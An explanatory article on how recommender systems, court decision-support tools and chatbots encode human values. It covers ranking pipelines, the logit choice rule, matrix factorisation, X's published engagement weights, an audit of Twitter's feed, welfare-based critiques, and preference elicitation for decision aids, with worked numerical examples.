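# How advisory AI systems represent human values: preferences, models of cognition, principles and fairness

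## What advisory systems do and where values enter

An advisory AI system is software that ranks or recommends options while a person keeps the final choice. A video app ranks clips, and the viewer picks one. A court's software shows a judge a risk score, and the judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. A chatbot advises an employee on whether to take a promotion, and the employee decides.

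Researchers call the video app a recommender system because it selects and orders items for a user, and the court's software a decision-support system because it helps someone decide a case. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3)*, a recommender system is any automated system that a platform uses to suggest information or just to set the "relative order or prominence" of what people see.

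Chatbots came to the advisory role later, but people already use them for it often. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) draws on a random sample of 1 million conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot. People wanted personal guidance in roughly 6% of them, and 26% of those conversations concerned work and career. In Marketplace's *What are people using AI chatbots for* (2025), David Deming, an economist who co-wrote OpenAI's study of ChatGPT, names personally tailored advice and instructions as the biggest use of that chatbot.

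All of these systems need some working notion of what is good for someone, not only a list of what is bad. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) uses news as an example. Banning false stories still leaves a recommender with a great many true ones, and designers have to decide how to rank them. The paper defines values as "what a person or group of people consider important in life". These values enter an advisory system through decisions that often look purely technical.

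### The pipeline, step by step

Most large recommenders follow much the same steps. The social network X is an unusually open example because it released the code for its "For You" feed in January 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026). Courtroom tools and chatbots have only rough counterparts to these steps.

The process starts with a pool of candidate options. Moderation removes what breaks the platform's rules, and a fast, rough search cuts the remainder, possibly billions of items, to a few hundred or a few thousand. X (2026) fills its pool with recent posts by accounts the user follows and posts from the rest of the network that match the user's history. Whoever sets up this step decides which options a person can choose from. For example, a court tool that scores only release and detention leaves out supervised release, and a chatbot that treats a question about a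 promotion as a yes-or-no choice leaves out asking for it six months later.

Next the system gathers data about the user. X's ranking model uses a record of what the user liked, replied to and shared, and the company says it has dropped every hand-made feature. Deciding what may count as evidence about a person is a value judgment. A platform might be able to infer an illness early enough to help, but privacy is a reason not to try. European law limits designers' discretion by requiring very large platforms to offer users a recommender that does not rely on profiling, according to a European Parliament summary.

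A model then makes predictions from these data. For each post, X's model estimates the probability that the user will take each of fifteen actions, including liking, replying, lingering, muting the author and reporting the post. It doesn't predict whether the user will be glad afterwards. Choosing what to predict is probably the most consequential value judgment in the sequence, and it's easy to miss because designers tend to predict what they can record. A court tool that predicts new arrests reflects where the police patrol as well as what defendants do. Even a sensible-looking measure can be unfair to some users. Stray and colleagues give the example of time spent on a page. If older people read more slowly, a system that treats reading time as satisfaction will overestimate how satisfied they are.

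The system then folds its predictions into one number, the ranking score:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

X gives likes, reposts and shares positive weights, and blocks, mutes and reports negative ones. These weights determine how many expected likes offset one expected report. Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires platforms to explain their main ranking parameters in plain language. A chatbot's developers do the scoring beforehand, when they train the model towards answers that earn a high rating, and the chatbot doesn't calculate a weighted sum like X's during the conversation.

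Designers add constraints by adjusting a system's scores or by applying further rules after scoring. X lowers the scores of posts from authors who would otherwise appear repeatedly, and it screens the selected posts again for spam and gore. Many other systems re-rank the top items to vary topics or sources. A designer who adds such a rule is judging that something matters besides the predicted reactions to each post.

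The way a system presents its output also involves value judgments. People pay less attention to items further down a list, so a tiny difference in score can greatly change how many people see an item. A judge may see "7 out of 10" or "high risk", and whoever set the threshold for "high" has already taken a view on how much risk a court should tolerate. Some interfaces give users controls, which may do less than they appear to. Stray and colleagues cite an experiment in which users reported more satisfaction with a feed that had controls, even though the controls had random effects.

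Then the person chooses, and designers decide how much effort it takes to refuse. With autoplay, doing nothing counts as accepting. Similarly, a judge who must write a justification for departing from the score, but not for following it, has to do more work to reject it.

Finally, the choice becomes new data, and someone has to decide what a click means. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) points out that standard evaluation treats behaviour as the ground truth for satisfaction. Lecture slides from the ACM Europe Digital Humanism Summer School (2026), by contrast, class a view alone as a sign only of exposure. The data are also incomplete, because they don't show whether a detained defendant would have returned to court or whether a viewer would have loved a film the system never recommended.

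Some newer systems try to replace the separate steps with a single model that generates recommendations directly from a user's history. *Gryphon-v2* (2026) explains that each stage of a multi-stage recommender usually has its own objective, which makes the final result hard to optimise. OneRec, built by the Chinese video company Kuaishou, pioneered the single-model design, but *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026) describes how separate scoring returned. Time spent in the app rose by 0.01% over the old pipeline when OneRec showed users its own top results, and by 0.54% when a second model chose from 512 candidates that OneRec produced. Both designs were judged by time in the app, and merging the steps did not settle whether that was the right measure.

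### Utility and the logit choice rule

Behind most of these scores stands the idea of utility, a number for how good an option is for someone, by a stated standard. To get from utilities to predictions about behaviour, a system needs a rule for how people choose. The most common is the logit choice rule, which gives the probability that a person picks option a over option b:

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(a) − u(b))))

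If a thriller series has utility 2 for a viewer and a documentary has utility 1, the difference is 1, and the rule predicts that she picks the thriller with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. Equal utilities would give 50%, and a difference of 3 would give about 95%. The rule therefore allows for people who usually, but not always, choose the option with the higher utility.

The formula also works backwards, which is how a system infers utilities from a viewing log. If she picked the thriller 73 times in 100, the gap in utility must be ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. Developers use the same formula, under the name Bradley–Terry, to train chatbots on people's choices between two answers. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes the general method as building a reward function from the preferences people show, then adjusting the model to maximise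 it.

One limit of the rule is that its prediction depends only on the difference between the two utilities. Utilities of 12 and 11 give the same 73% chance of choosing the higher-rated programme as utilities of 2 and 1, so a log of choices between two programmes isn't enough to tell whether the viewer loves both or finds both dreary.

The other appears when there is a third option. The general form of the rule gives each option a share proportional to exp(u), so the odds between any two options never depend on what else is on offer. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it goes back to an axiom of the psychologist R. Duncan Luce. If a second thriller is added, nearly identical to the first and also with utility 2, the documentary's predicted share drops from 27% to about 16%, although a viewer who felt like a documentary on 27 evenings out of 100 presumably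 still does. *Welfare-Optimized Recommender Systems* (2022), which builds on Luce's axiom, acknowledges that it may not always hold and suggests nested models, which treat similar options as a group, as a possible repair.

### Choice, preference and welfare

The viewer's choice, preference and welfare are different things. Her choice is the programme she plays, her preference is what she wants, whether or not she gets to act on it, and her welfare is how well her life goes. The logit rule ties a number to her choices, and that number need not measure her preference or her welfare.

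What a person chooses, what she prefers and what is good for her can easily differ. A viewer may play a thriller because it started by itself, or because she had never heard of the documentary she could have watched instead, and then her choice reveals little about her preference. Or she may want the thriller wholeheartedly and sleep badly after it. Stray and colleagues list further reasons for such differences, including coercion, addiction, lowered expectations and the unavailability of what someone wants. In one well-documented case, many people report watching more television than they endorse in retrospect, as Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) note in *What are you optimizing for?*

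*What Does it Mean to Give Someone What They Want?* (2022), a note from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, argues that observing people's choices cannot tell anyone what they want or what is best for them. That seems too strong if it means that choices are no evidence at all. Stray and colleagues hold that behaviour usually correlates with value but does not capture it. They add that behavioural data has a practical advantage, because platforms have many orders of magnitude more of it than they have survey answers.

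Asking people which option they prefer doesn't reliably reveal their values either. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) examined chatbot conversations about values or controversial topics in which users had picked a preferred answer and explained why. Only 11.4% of the explanations explicitly mentioned a fit with the user's values. Other possible reasons included fluency, accuracy and helpfulness. Some users may have left their values unstated, so values could have influenced a larger share of the choices, but a developer who treats every such choice as an expression of values will often be wrong.

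Serving a user's welfare directly is also difficult, because someone else must judge what is good for her. Stray and colleagues give the example of a user whose behaviour suggests an eating disorder and who asks for diet videos. They ask whether it is reasonable, or even obligatory, to thwart her request if research indicates that such videos harm people in her position, but they leave the question open.

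### Four representations of one evening

Designers have four main ways to build a notion of the good into an advisory system, and the viewer's evening shows how they differ.

A system that uses learned preferences stores a utility for each title, fitted to what she has watched or rated. It puts the title with the highest utility first, which here is the thriller.

With a cognitive model, the system stores an account of how her choices arise, for instance that 1.5 of the thriller's 2 points come from the pull of a cliffhanger. It subtracts that pull and chooses the option with the highest remaining score, which is the documentary, with 1 point to the thriller's 0.5.

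A system that uses a normative principle stores a standard that someone set independently of the user's choices, such as "late-evening suggestions should leave time for sleep", and makes the suggestions that best fit it.

A system with a fairness constraint stores a rule about how benefits or attention must be spread, such as a minimum share of top places for small studios. It then maximises its usual score within that rule.

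The 1.5 in the cognitive model is questionable. A thriller worth 2 and a thriller worth 0.5 with a pull of 1.5 both lead to the same prediction of 73%, so the modeller can't tell them apart from the viewing log without other evidence or an assumption. The fairness constraint addresses a problem that a single viewer would never notice. Sorting by score puts the thriller first every night, even though the logit rule predicts that the documentary would be chosen on 27 evenings in 100. A rule that made attention proportional to value would sometimes put the documentary first.

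Real systems combine these representations. X's feed joins learned predictions with fixed rules about gore and repeated authors. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues found that companies often follow the same steps to add a value to a running recommender. Staff identify a problem such as clickbait, people label examples of it, and a model trained on those labels changes the ranking. The new value may become an extra training objective, a measure that managers check before each launch, or a filter applied when items are served. In each case someone has to decide how many clicks to give up for a given reduction in clickbait.

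### Origins of the field

Recommender systems grew out of collaborative filtering, a 1990s technique that picks items for one user from patterns across many. The name dates from 1997, when Paul Resnick and Hal Varian edited a special section of *Communications of the ACM*. A blog note from 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, argues that the word "recommender" helped to present as suggestion what might equally have been called influence. Around the same time, Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn at the University of Washington were developing value-sensitive design, which asks designers to work out whom a technology affects and what those people care about, and to combine this with empirical study and technical changes. A 2022 synthesis by Stray and colleagues drew on both lines of work. It was written by 21 people from universities, civil society and companies including Meta, Google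 and Spotify. The journal version, by Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2023), lists 32 values, from privacy and entertainment to duty, refined after a workshop of about 40 people, almost all based in the United States. The organisers expected this bias and tried to offset it by adding, among other things, African philosophical traditions.

Researchers have listed many values but have not yet agreed on a theory of how to serve them. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue that recommender researchers still justify their work by appealing to preference satisfaction, without a coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare relate. Research on chatbots has a similar problem. Smart and colleagues read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use preferences in their place.

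## Preferences inferred from behaviour

Most recommenders learn what a user wants from records of what the user has done. They rely on revealed preference, the idea that people's choices show what they want. *It's time to rethink the assumptions that guide the design*, by economists in Tech Policy Press, argues that every engagement metric, from daily active users to viewing time, is based on this theory, although the companies don't state it.

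A record of someone's behaviour usually covers only a small share of the options available to them. A subscriber to a video service may have watched 200 of its 20,000 programmes, so the service has to predict whether they would like the other 19,800.

### Matrix factorisation

The classic way to make those guesses is matrix factorisation, which starts from a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. In this example, four people have rated four programmes from 1 to 5, and one rating is missing.

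| | Thriller | Documentary | Sitcom | Heist comedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 3 | 4 | ? |
| Ben | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Cem | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Dina | 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

The method gives every user and every item a vector, which is a short list of numbers, and an offset. The offsets allow for people who rate generously and programmes that nearly everyone likes. The prediction is then

predicted rating = baseline + user offset + item offset + (user vector · item vector)

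The last term is a dot product: multiply the two first numbers together, multiply the two second numbers together, and add the results.

One set of numbers that reproduces all fifteen known ratings has a baseline of 3, offsets of 1 for Cem and the documentary, and offsets of 0 for everyone and everything else. The user vectors are (1, 1) for Ana, (−1, 1) for Ben, (1, −1) for Cem and (−1, −1) for Dina. The item vectors are (1, 0) for the thriller, (−1, 0) for the documentary, (0, 1) for the sitcom and (1, 1) for the heist comedy. Cem's calculated rating of the documentary is 3 + 1 + 1 + (1 × −1) + (−1 × 0) = 4, which is what he gave it. Ana's predicted rating of the heist comedy is 3 + 0 + 0 + (1 × 1) + (1 × 1) = 5, so the system recommends it to her. This prediction depends on how the other three users rated the heist comedy and on how their remaining ratings compare with hers.

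To find such numbers, a computer starts from random ones and corrects them a little at a time. Suppose that partway through training Ana's vector is (0.5, 0.5) and the thriller's is already (1, 0). The predicted rating is 3.5, half a point too low. With a step size of 0.1, the first number in Ana's vector rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 1, to 0.55, and the second stays where it is because the thriller has a 0 in that place. The computer repeats this over all the known ratings until this total stops shrinking:

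Σ (rating − predicted rating)² + λ × (sum of the squared vector entries and offsets)

The term after λ penalises large numbers, which stops the system from inferring that someone has an extreme taste from only two ratings. Real systems use vectors of tens or hundreds of numbers.

Nobody defined the first number in each vector as a taste for suspense or the second as a taste for jokes. If the first number in every vector changes sign, all the predictions stay the same. Ana's vector is therefore useful for predicting her ratings, but it isn't a readable account of what she values.

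The sum also gives more weight to people who rate more programmes. A person with 500 ratings adds 500 errors to it and a person with five adds only five, so the heavy rater has far more influence on the programmes' vectors. Stray and colleagues compare recommenders to voting procedures for this kind of reason. Both combine many people's preferences mechanically, but somebody still has to make a moral decision about how to combine them.

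Two people with similar ratings or habits may also differ in what benefits them. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* gives the example of two people who visit the same places but feel very differently about the journey.

Even ratings are a doubtful measure of preference. Four stars are better than three, but the step from three to four may not mean the same as the step from one to two, and squared error treats the two steps as equal. Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025) recall in *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* that the recommender researcher Xavier Amatriain made this complaint in 2011. They argue that the field has since changed its data and models but kept the underlying assumptions.

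### Clicks and watch time instead of ratings

Few people rate what they watch, but nearly everyone leaves a log of clicks, purchases and minutes watched. Implicit feedback is the use of these logs in place of ratings.

A log contains no clear dislikes. An empty cell may mean that Ana rejected the documentary or that she never saw it on the menu. A common workaround is to enter 1 for everything she played and 0 for everything she didn't, then weight each entry by a confidence such as 1 + 10 × hours watched. A series she watched for three hours gets a weight of 31, and a programme she never opened gets a weight of 1. During training, an error on the series therefore counts 31 times as much as an error of the same size on the unopened programme.

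Another method, Bayesian personalised ranking, pairs an item the user chose with one she didn't and applies the logit rule to push the chosen item's score above the other's. Said and colleagues object that this assumes a small set of clicks reveals a person's true order of preference. If she chose the thriller, the training treats it as preferred to the documentary, even if the documentary was nine screens down the menu.

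Watch time seems more informative than a click, but it also needs interpreting. Twenty minutes of viewing could mean that someone watched a whole sitcom episode or gave up on a disappointing film.

### Weights on predicted actions

Large feeds predict many kinds of behaviour and combine the predicted probabilities in the ranking score, the weighted sum described in the previous section. On 13 August 2026 X published the weights it was using for its main feed. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists them. The example below uses three of these weights, with invented predictions for two posts.

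| Action | X's weight | Friend's holiday photo | Jibe at a political party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 6% |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 5% |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The photo scores 0.100 + 0.050 − 0.043, or about 0.107. The jibe scores 0.030 + 0.250 − 0.130, or about 0.150, so it ranks first. If the reply weight drops from 5 to 1, the photo scores 0.067 and the jibe −0.050, and the order reverses. The two scores are equal at a reply weight of about 3.9.

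Both orders are based on the same predictions about the user, so better predictions wouldn't settle which order is right. That depends on how much a reply is worth, and a reply may be a pleasant exchange or a quarrel with a stranger. A company can run experiments to find the weight that keeps people in the app longest, but then it has chosen time in the app as its standard.

X's other weights include 1 for a repost, 4 for following the author, 20 for copying a post's link, −58.8 for muting the author and −234 for reporting the post. According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code, the model now makes about sixty predictions for each post, compared with the fifteen listed in the January release. Each predicted second of viewing adds 0.004, so 125 predicted seconds count as much as a like predicted with certainty.

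The weights in X's code multiply the chance that a particular viewer will like or report a post, not the number of likes or reports it has already received. People who read the code soon divided the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, so X added a note to correct them. Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so they need a large weight to have any effect. If a viewer has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance of reporting it, the chance of a like adds 0.05 to the post's score and the chance of a report subtracts about 0.023.

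This is a fair reply to anyone who reads the weights as measures of how morally good or bad each action is. Some of the difference between 0.5 and −234 only corrects for the rarity of reports. But even after that correction, someone still has to decide how far a small risk of a report should lower the ranking of a post that the viewer will probably like.

X fairly often changes how much each type of engagement counts in its ranking. When the company, then called Twitter, first released ranking code in 2023, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, according to CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*. In August 2026, a reply counted as much as five retweets. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* noted at the time of the first release that platforms adjust these numbers frequently.

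*X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that in July 2026 X began to favour posts by mutuals, people who follow the user and whom the user follows back. JOPR found that the change raises the reply weight for mutuals' original posts from 5 to 20. So a mutual's post that the user would enjoy but not reply to gains almost nothing.

*X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, by Mick, reports that by December the weight of "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72, while the weight of a like had risen from 0.5 to 0.708. The penalty therefore shrank relative to likes: a predicted "not interested" now offsets about 79 equally probable likes, down from 86. Mick also found labels for posts that fish for replies, and a description by X of how these posts lose all credit for predicted replies, but he couldn't confirm that the rule was active. If it is, X has accepted that an action that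 is good evidence of value under one post can be poor evidence under another.

### What the inference assumes

A designer who treats scores like these as measures of what people want must assume that each user has one stable utility for each item, that the user chooses whichever item has the highest utility, apart from random errors, and that nothing outside the data explains the choices. The viewer from the previous section, who picks a thriller over a documentary on 73 evenings out of 100, shows what happens when each assumption fails.

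Her utilities may not be stable. Suppose she picks the thriller 95% of the time after a hard day at work and 51% of the time on other days. If half her days are hard, she picks it 73% of the time in the log, and the logit rule gives a utility gap of 1. The true gap is 3 on hard days and nearly 0 on the others, so the estimate is wrong every day. Models that divide a person into an impulsive and a patient self start by dropping the assumption that utilities are stable. The system's own recommendations may also gradually change her tastes.

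People's mistakes are also systematic rather than random. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* lists temptation, habit and settling for the first acceptable option among the reasons why choices are poor evidence of welfare. More data can average out random errors but not systematic ones. If a viewer plays thrillers out of habit, data from another thousand evenings will only reinforce the system's wrong estimate of how much they value thrillers.

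The system also never records some of the reasons for her choices. Suppose the thriller always has the top slot, and the top slot adds 0.6 to its apparent utility. The real gap in utility is then 0.4, and she would pick the thriller only about 60% of the time if the two programmes were side by side. If the thriller is on top in every logged choice, the system can't separate her taste from the effect of the layout. A friend's recommendation or a child in the room could distort the estimate in the same way.

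### Why predicting hidden clicks is a weak test

Researchers usually test a recommender by hiding part of the log of user behaviour. They might remove the last programme each user watched, train the model on the rest, and count how often the missing programme appears in the model's top ten recommendations. A high score seems to show that the model has learned what people like.

However, the hidden clicks come from the same people using the same menus. If the top slot drove the visible clicks, it also drove the hidden ones, so a model that attributes the slot's effect to taste will predict them well. Habit and real liking may also produce identical logs. The test can't distinguish between explanations that predict the same clicks, however large the dataset.

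It can also penalise improvement. If Ana's hidden programme is the thriller, a new model gets no credit for putting the heist comedy first, even though she would have enjoyed it more but never came across it. Said and colleagues object to the whole practice because it rewards finding items that users already found, when a recommender is meant to help them find better ones.

Off-policy evaluation partly corrects for what the old system chose to show. If the system showed a film to one viewer in ten, each click on that film counts ten times. The method cannot correct for a film the system never showed, because there are no clicks to multiply. Researchers can ask users or experts to judge items that were never shown, which Said and colleagues consider promising but hard to do on a large scale.

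The test has problems even as a measure of prediction. Said and colleagues cite evidence that standard software packages give different results for the same algorithm with the same settings, and that these differences are sometimes larger than the improvement a paper reports. Among papers about evaluation itself, 32% use only one metric.

Testing predictions can still expose a useless system, since a model that predicts clicks no better than chance has presumably learned nothing about anyone's preferences. Live experiments are better because users see the new recommendations and respond to them. But counting clicks or minutes in a live experiment still relies on the assumption that they measure value, and checking that assumption requires a second kind of evidence, such as asking the users.

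### An audit of Twitter's feed

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) surveyed 806 Twitter users in the United States over two weeks in February 2023. They preregistered the study, filing their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data.

A browser extension covered each participant's screen while it recorded the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking had picked for them. The team also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then judged these roughly twenty tweets in random order. For each tweet, they reported what emotions the author expressed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If it was political, they also answered questions about its leaning, its hostility to the other side, and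 their own feelings towards both sides.

The comparison with recent tweets matters because people choose whom to follow. If someone follows angry accounts, an angry feed may simply reflect that choice. Any anger in the ranked feed beyond what appears in the recent tweets must have another cause.

The table gives the difference between the ranked and chronological feeds in standard deviations, which measure how much answers varied in the chronological feed.

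| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

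Among political tweets alone, the increase in expressed anger was 0.75. Readers reported more happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety with the ranked feed. The team had expected it to leave them happier and less angry, since Twitter presumably wanted them to come back.

Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the platform when tweets are ranked by engagement, so their revealed preference is for engagement ranking. When asked what they wanted to see, however, people barely preferred it overall, and for political tweets they preferred the chronological feed. Engagement therefore carries some information about preferences, but for a whole category of content it can indicate the opposite of what people say they want, which would be hard to discover from engagement data alone.

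More recent evidence supports this. 24matins' *X pousse les contenus qui provoquent la colère* (August 2026) reported on a *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* study of 715 American users, which found that X's algorithm promotes posts that provoke anger. Reactions, especially replies, made these posts more visible, as one would expect from a formula that gives a reply ten times the weight of a like.

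In an exploratory analysis that was not preregistered, Milli and colleagues then built a new feed from users' stated preferences. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want more, then selected the ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed was less angry, sad, anxious, partisan and hostile than Twitter's.

The improvement was one-sided, though. Partisanship fell almost entirely because tweets from the other side disappeared. Hostility fell because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. Ranking by what people say they want could therefore show them more of what they already agree with.

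That finding conflicts with a study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, which Milli and colleagues discuss. In that study, ranking by stated preference reduced the share of posts from people of the user's own race or religion. Perhaps people often favour their own race by reflex and stop when they think about it, but endorse favouring their own party even on reflection.

The pool also held only about twenty tweets, half of them picked for engagement, so it may have contained few civil tweets from the other side to promote. When the team broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side, hostility fell sharply and the share of agreeable tweets didn't rise. A modest extra rule may be enough to avoid the problem, although the researchers added this one without users asking for it.

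Several factors limit how well the audit's results generalise. Participants were younger than Twitter users generally (53% were aged 18 to 34, against 33% in a national survey) and more likely to be Democrats. They judged every tweet, while real users scroll past most of them. The audit also measured feelings just after reading, whereas experiments on Facebook and Instagram that lasted from two weeks to three months found no significant effect of the ranking algorithm on hostility between parties. Finally, chronological feeds don't reflect users' choices alone, because people often follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them.

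### Does satisfying preferences justify a recommender?

The audit shows that two measures of preference give different results, but it doesn't establish which of them a feed ought to serve. Khosrowi and Beck have this gap in mind when they criticise the usual justification for recommenders, which is that recommenders estimate what people prefer, people are better off when they get what they prefer, and so good estimates make people better off. They reply that this argument needs a theory of welfare-relevant preferences, meaning an account of which preferences make a life go better when they are satisfied. In their view, most of the field has no such theory and relies on an older economics that behavioural science and philosophy have since undermined.

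"Preference" can mean whatever drives a person's choices. A log of choices is good evidence of preferences in this sense, but there's little reason to think that satisfying them always helps the person. A compulsive gambler, for example, prefers another bet. "Preference" can also mean what a person would want with full information and a clear head. Satisfying preferences of this kind probably does help, but a log of choices is weak evidence of them. The usual justification for satisfying preferences inferred from behaviour seems to work only because it relies on the first meaning in its claim about data and the second in its claim about benefit.

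Defenders of recommenders can argue that these systems do people some good even without a philosophy behind them. Almost anyone would prefer Netflix's suggestions to twenty random titles. A stronger defence uses the economic concept of consumer surplus, the difference between what something is worth to a buyer and what she pays for it. If a lamp is worth €30 to her and costs €20, her surplus is €10. Donnelly and colleagues used a large field experiment to estimate the surplus that personalised rankings create. According to the summary in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, they found substantial gains over a ranking that shows everyone the same bestsellers, though some consumers gained much more than others.

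This result is serious because it involves real shoppers and compares personalised rankings with an alternative a shop might use. It would be hard to explain if behavioural data carried no information about what suits people.

How far it answers Khosrowi and Beck depends on where estimates of surplus come from. In a model with the logit rule, the usual formula is

expected surplus = (1/m) × ln Σ exp(u) + a constant

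where u is the utility of each available option after its price, and m is the utility of one extra euro. Suppose a page shows a shopper two lamps with utilities 2 and 1, and a personalised page replaces the weaker lamp with another that has utility 2. The logarithm rises from 2.31 to 2.69. If m is 0.5, she gains about €0.76. But the utilities come from what shoppers chose, so the formula takes the link between choice and welfare as given. It also inherits the logit rule's trouble with near-duplicates, and credits her with the same €0.76 even if the new lamp is a copy of the first.

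Surplus estimated from a purchase can also turn out to be wrong after the sale. A player who pays €20 for a game that she expects to be worth €30 appears in the data with a surplus of €10. If she gets bored within an hour and the game turns out to be worth €5 to her, she has lost €15, but the recorded surplus is still €10.

The evidence on surplus shows that personalised rankings help people find things they are more willing to pay for, which is a narrower claim than the usual justification. Whether that improves their lives depends on how well they judge what they're buying. Someone buying her third office chair probably judges well, and she can return it if she doesn't like it. A free feed has no price that might make its users stop and think, and they can't get back the time they spend scrolling. Khosrowi and Beck's criticism is therefore much more damaging to the case for personalised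 feeds than to the case for personalised rankings of furniture.

Better experiments can make choices a more reliable guide to preferences. In *Welfare Properties of Profit Maximizing Recommender Systems*, Zhang, Ferreira and colleagues used a field experiment in which a video-on-demand firm randomised both the prices of films and the slots in which it recommended them. This randomisation let the researchers separate the effect of a prominent slot from the appeal of the film. They wanted to know whether a firm that picks its recommender for profit might hurt its customers, which rising sales alone can't rule out.

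Other researchers build a notion of welfare into the system from the start. *Welfare-Optimized Recommender Systems* proposes using prices to move from maximising clicks to maximising welfare. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* applies the idea of welfare to outings, where a bad suggestion wastes time and petrol. It defines net utility as the benefit of the activity minus the cost of getting there, plus a random term, and sets two conditions that a system can check before recommending anything. The probability that net utility is at least zero must be high enough, and the expected regret, meaning the shortfall from the best option available, must stay below a set limit.

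Suppose a restaurant across town has a benefit of 3 and a travel cost of 2.5, and a nearby café has a benefit of 2 and a travel cost of 0.5. Ranking by benefit alone puts the restaurant first. The restaurant's net utility is 0.5, so the trip is probably worth making and may well pass the check on probability. But the café's net utility is 1.5, so a system with a strict limit on regret would suggest the café or make no suggestion.

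This partly provides what Khosrowi and Beck ask for, because it states what counts as a benefit and allows the system to recommend nothing. So far it has been tested only in a simulation with artificial travellers, since nobody can observe the evening a real person would have had without the recommendation. A real system would also have to estimate the restaurant's benefit, probably from past visits.

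A final safeguard is to let users choose their own recommendation algorithm. Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, ran an experiment on how consumers choose between recommenders and concluded that relying on their choice to curb abuse by platforms is not straightforward. Schleef was more hopeful about platforms selling better recommendations for a fee.

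## Values that people state

A designer can ask people what they want instead of inferring it from their clicks. The answers, called stated preferences, need as much interpretation as clicks do. Someone has to choose the questions and turn the answers into numbers, and the same person may answer differently a week later.

### Weights and comparison questions

Decision aids traditionally use multi-attribute utility. The aid describes each option by a few attributes, the person says how much each attribute matters to her, and the option's utility is a weighted sum:

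utility = Σ (weight of attribute × option's level on that attribute)

Suppose a patient with a bad knee is choosing between surgery and physiotherapy. The levels below run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and her weights add up to 1.

| Attribute | Surgery | Physiotherapy | Her weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain relief | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Quick recovery | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Low cost | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

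Surgery scores 0.54 + 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.64 and physiotherapy scores 0.30 + 0.16 + 0.14 = 0.60, so the aid suggests surgery. If she moves 0.1 of the weight from pain relief to quick recovery, surgery drops to 0.57 and physiotherapy rises to 0.63.

A weighted sum assumes that a gain on one attribute can always make up for a loss on another. A patient who would lose her job after a month off work might refuse a slower recovery no matter how much extra pain relief it offered, and fixed weights can't represent that.

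Few people could say whether pain relief deserves a weight of 0.6 or 0.5. Choosing between two concrete options is easier, so many surveys use comparisons, and researchers calculate the weights from the answers. Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020) note in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* that people make fewer errors when they pick one of two options than when they rate how strongly they prefer one to the other. Surveys usually stop at about ten questions to avoid tiring people.

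In the knee example, the aid could start with two imaginary treatments. The first has the best pain relief but the slowest recovery and the highest cost. The second has the worst pain relief but the fastest recovery and the lowest cost. If the patient picks the second, pain relief must have less than half of the total weight. Physiotherapy then has the higher utility whatever the other two weights are, so no more questions are needed.

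If she picks the first treatment, her weight on pain relief is above 0.5, which doesn't settle whether surgery is better for her. The aid might then improve the second treatment by giving it a third of the maximum pain relief. If she still picks the first, her weight on pain relief is above 0.6, so surgery must be better for her. If she switches, the weight is between 0.5 and 0.6, and surgery could still be better or worse than the alternative.

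Neither question determines all three weights, but either can settle the choice of treatment. Vayanos and colleagues apply this principle by choosing questions that will improve the final recommendation even if the answers are the least helpful ones possible. Their method also allows for some inconsistency in the answers. Earlier methods mostly tried to estimate the weights as precisely as possible.

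When the aid has no more questions to ask, it has to recommend a treatment under uncertainty. If it knows only that the weight on pain relief is between 0.5 and 0.6, wrongly choosing surgery could leave the patient worse off by up to 0.10 in utility, and wrongly choosing physiotherapy by up to 0.08. An aid that minimises the worst possible regret therefore suggests physiotherapy.

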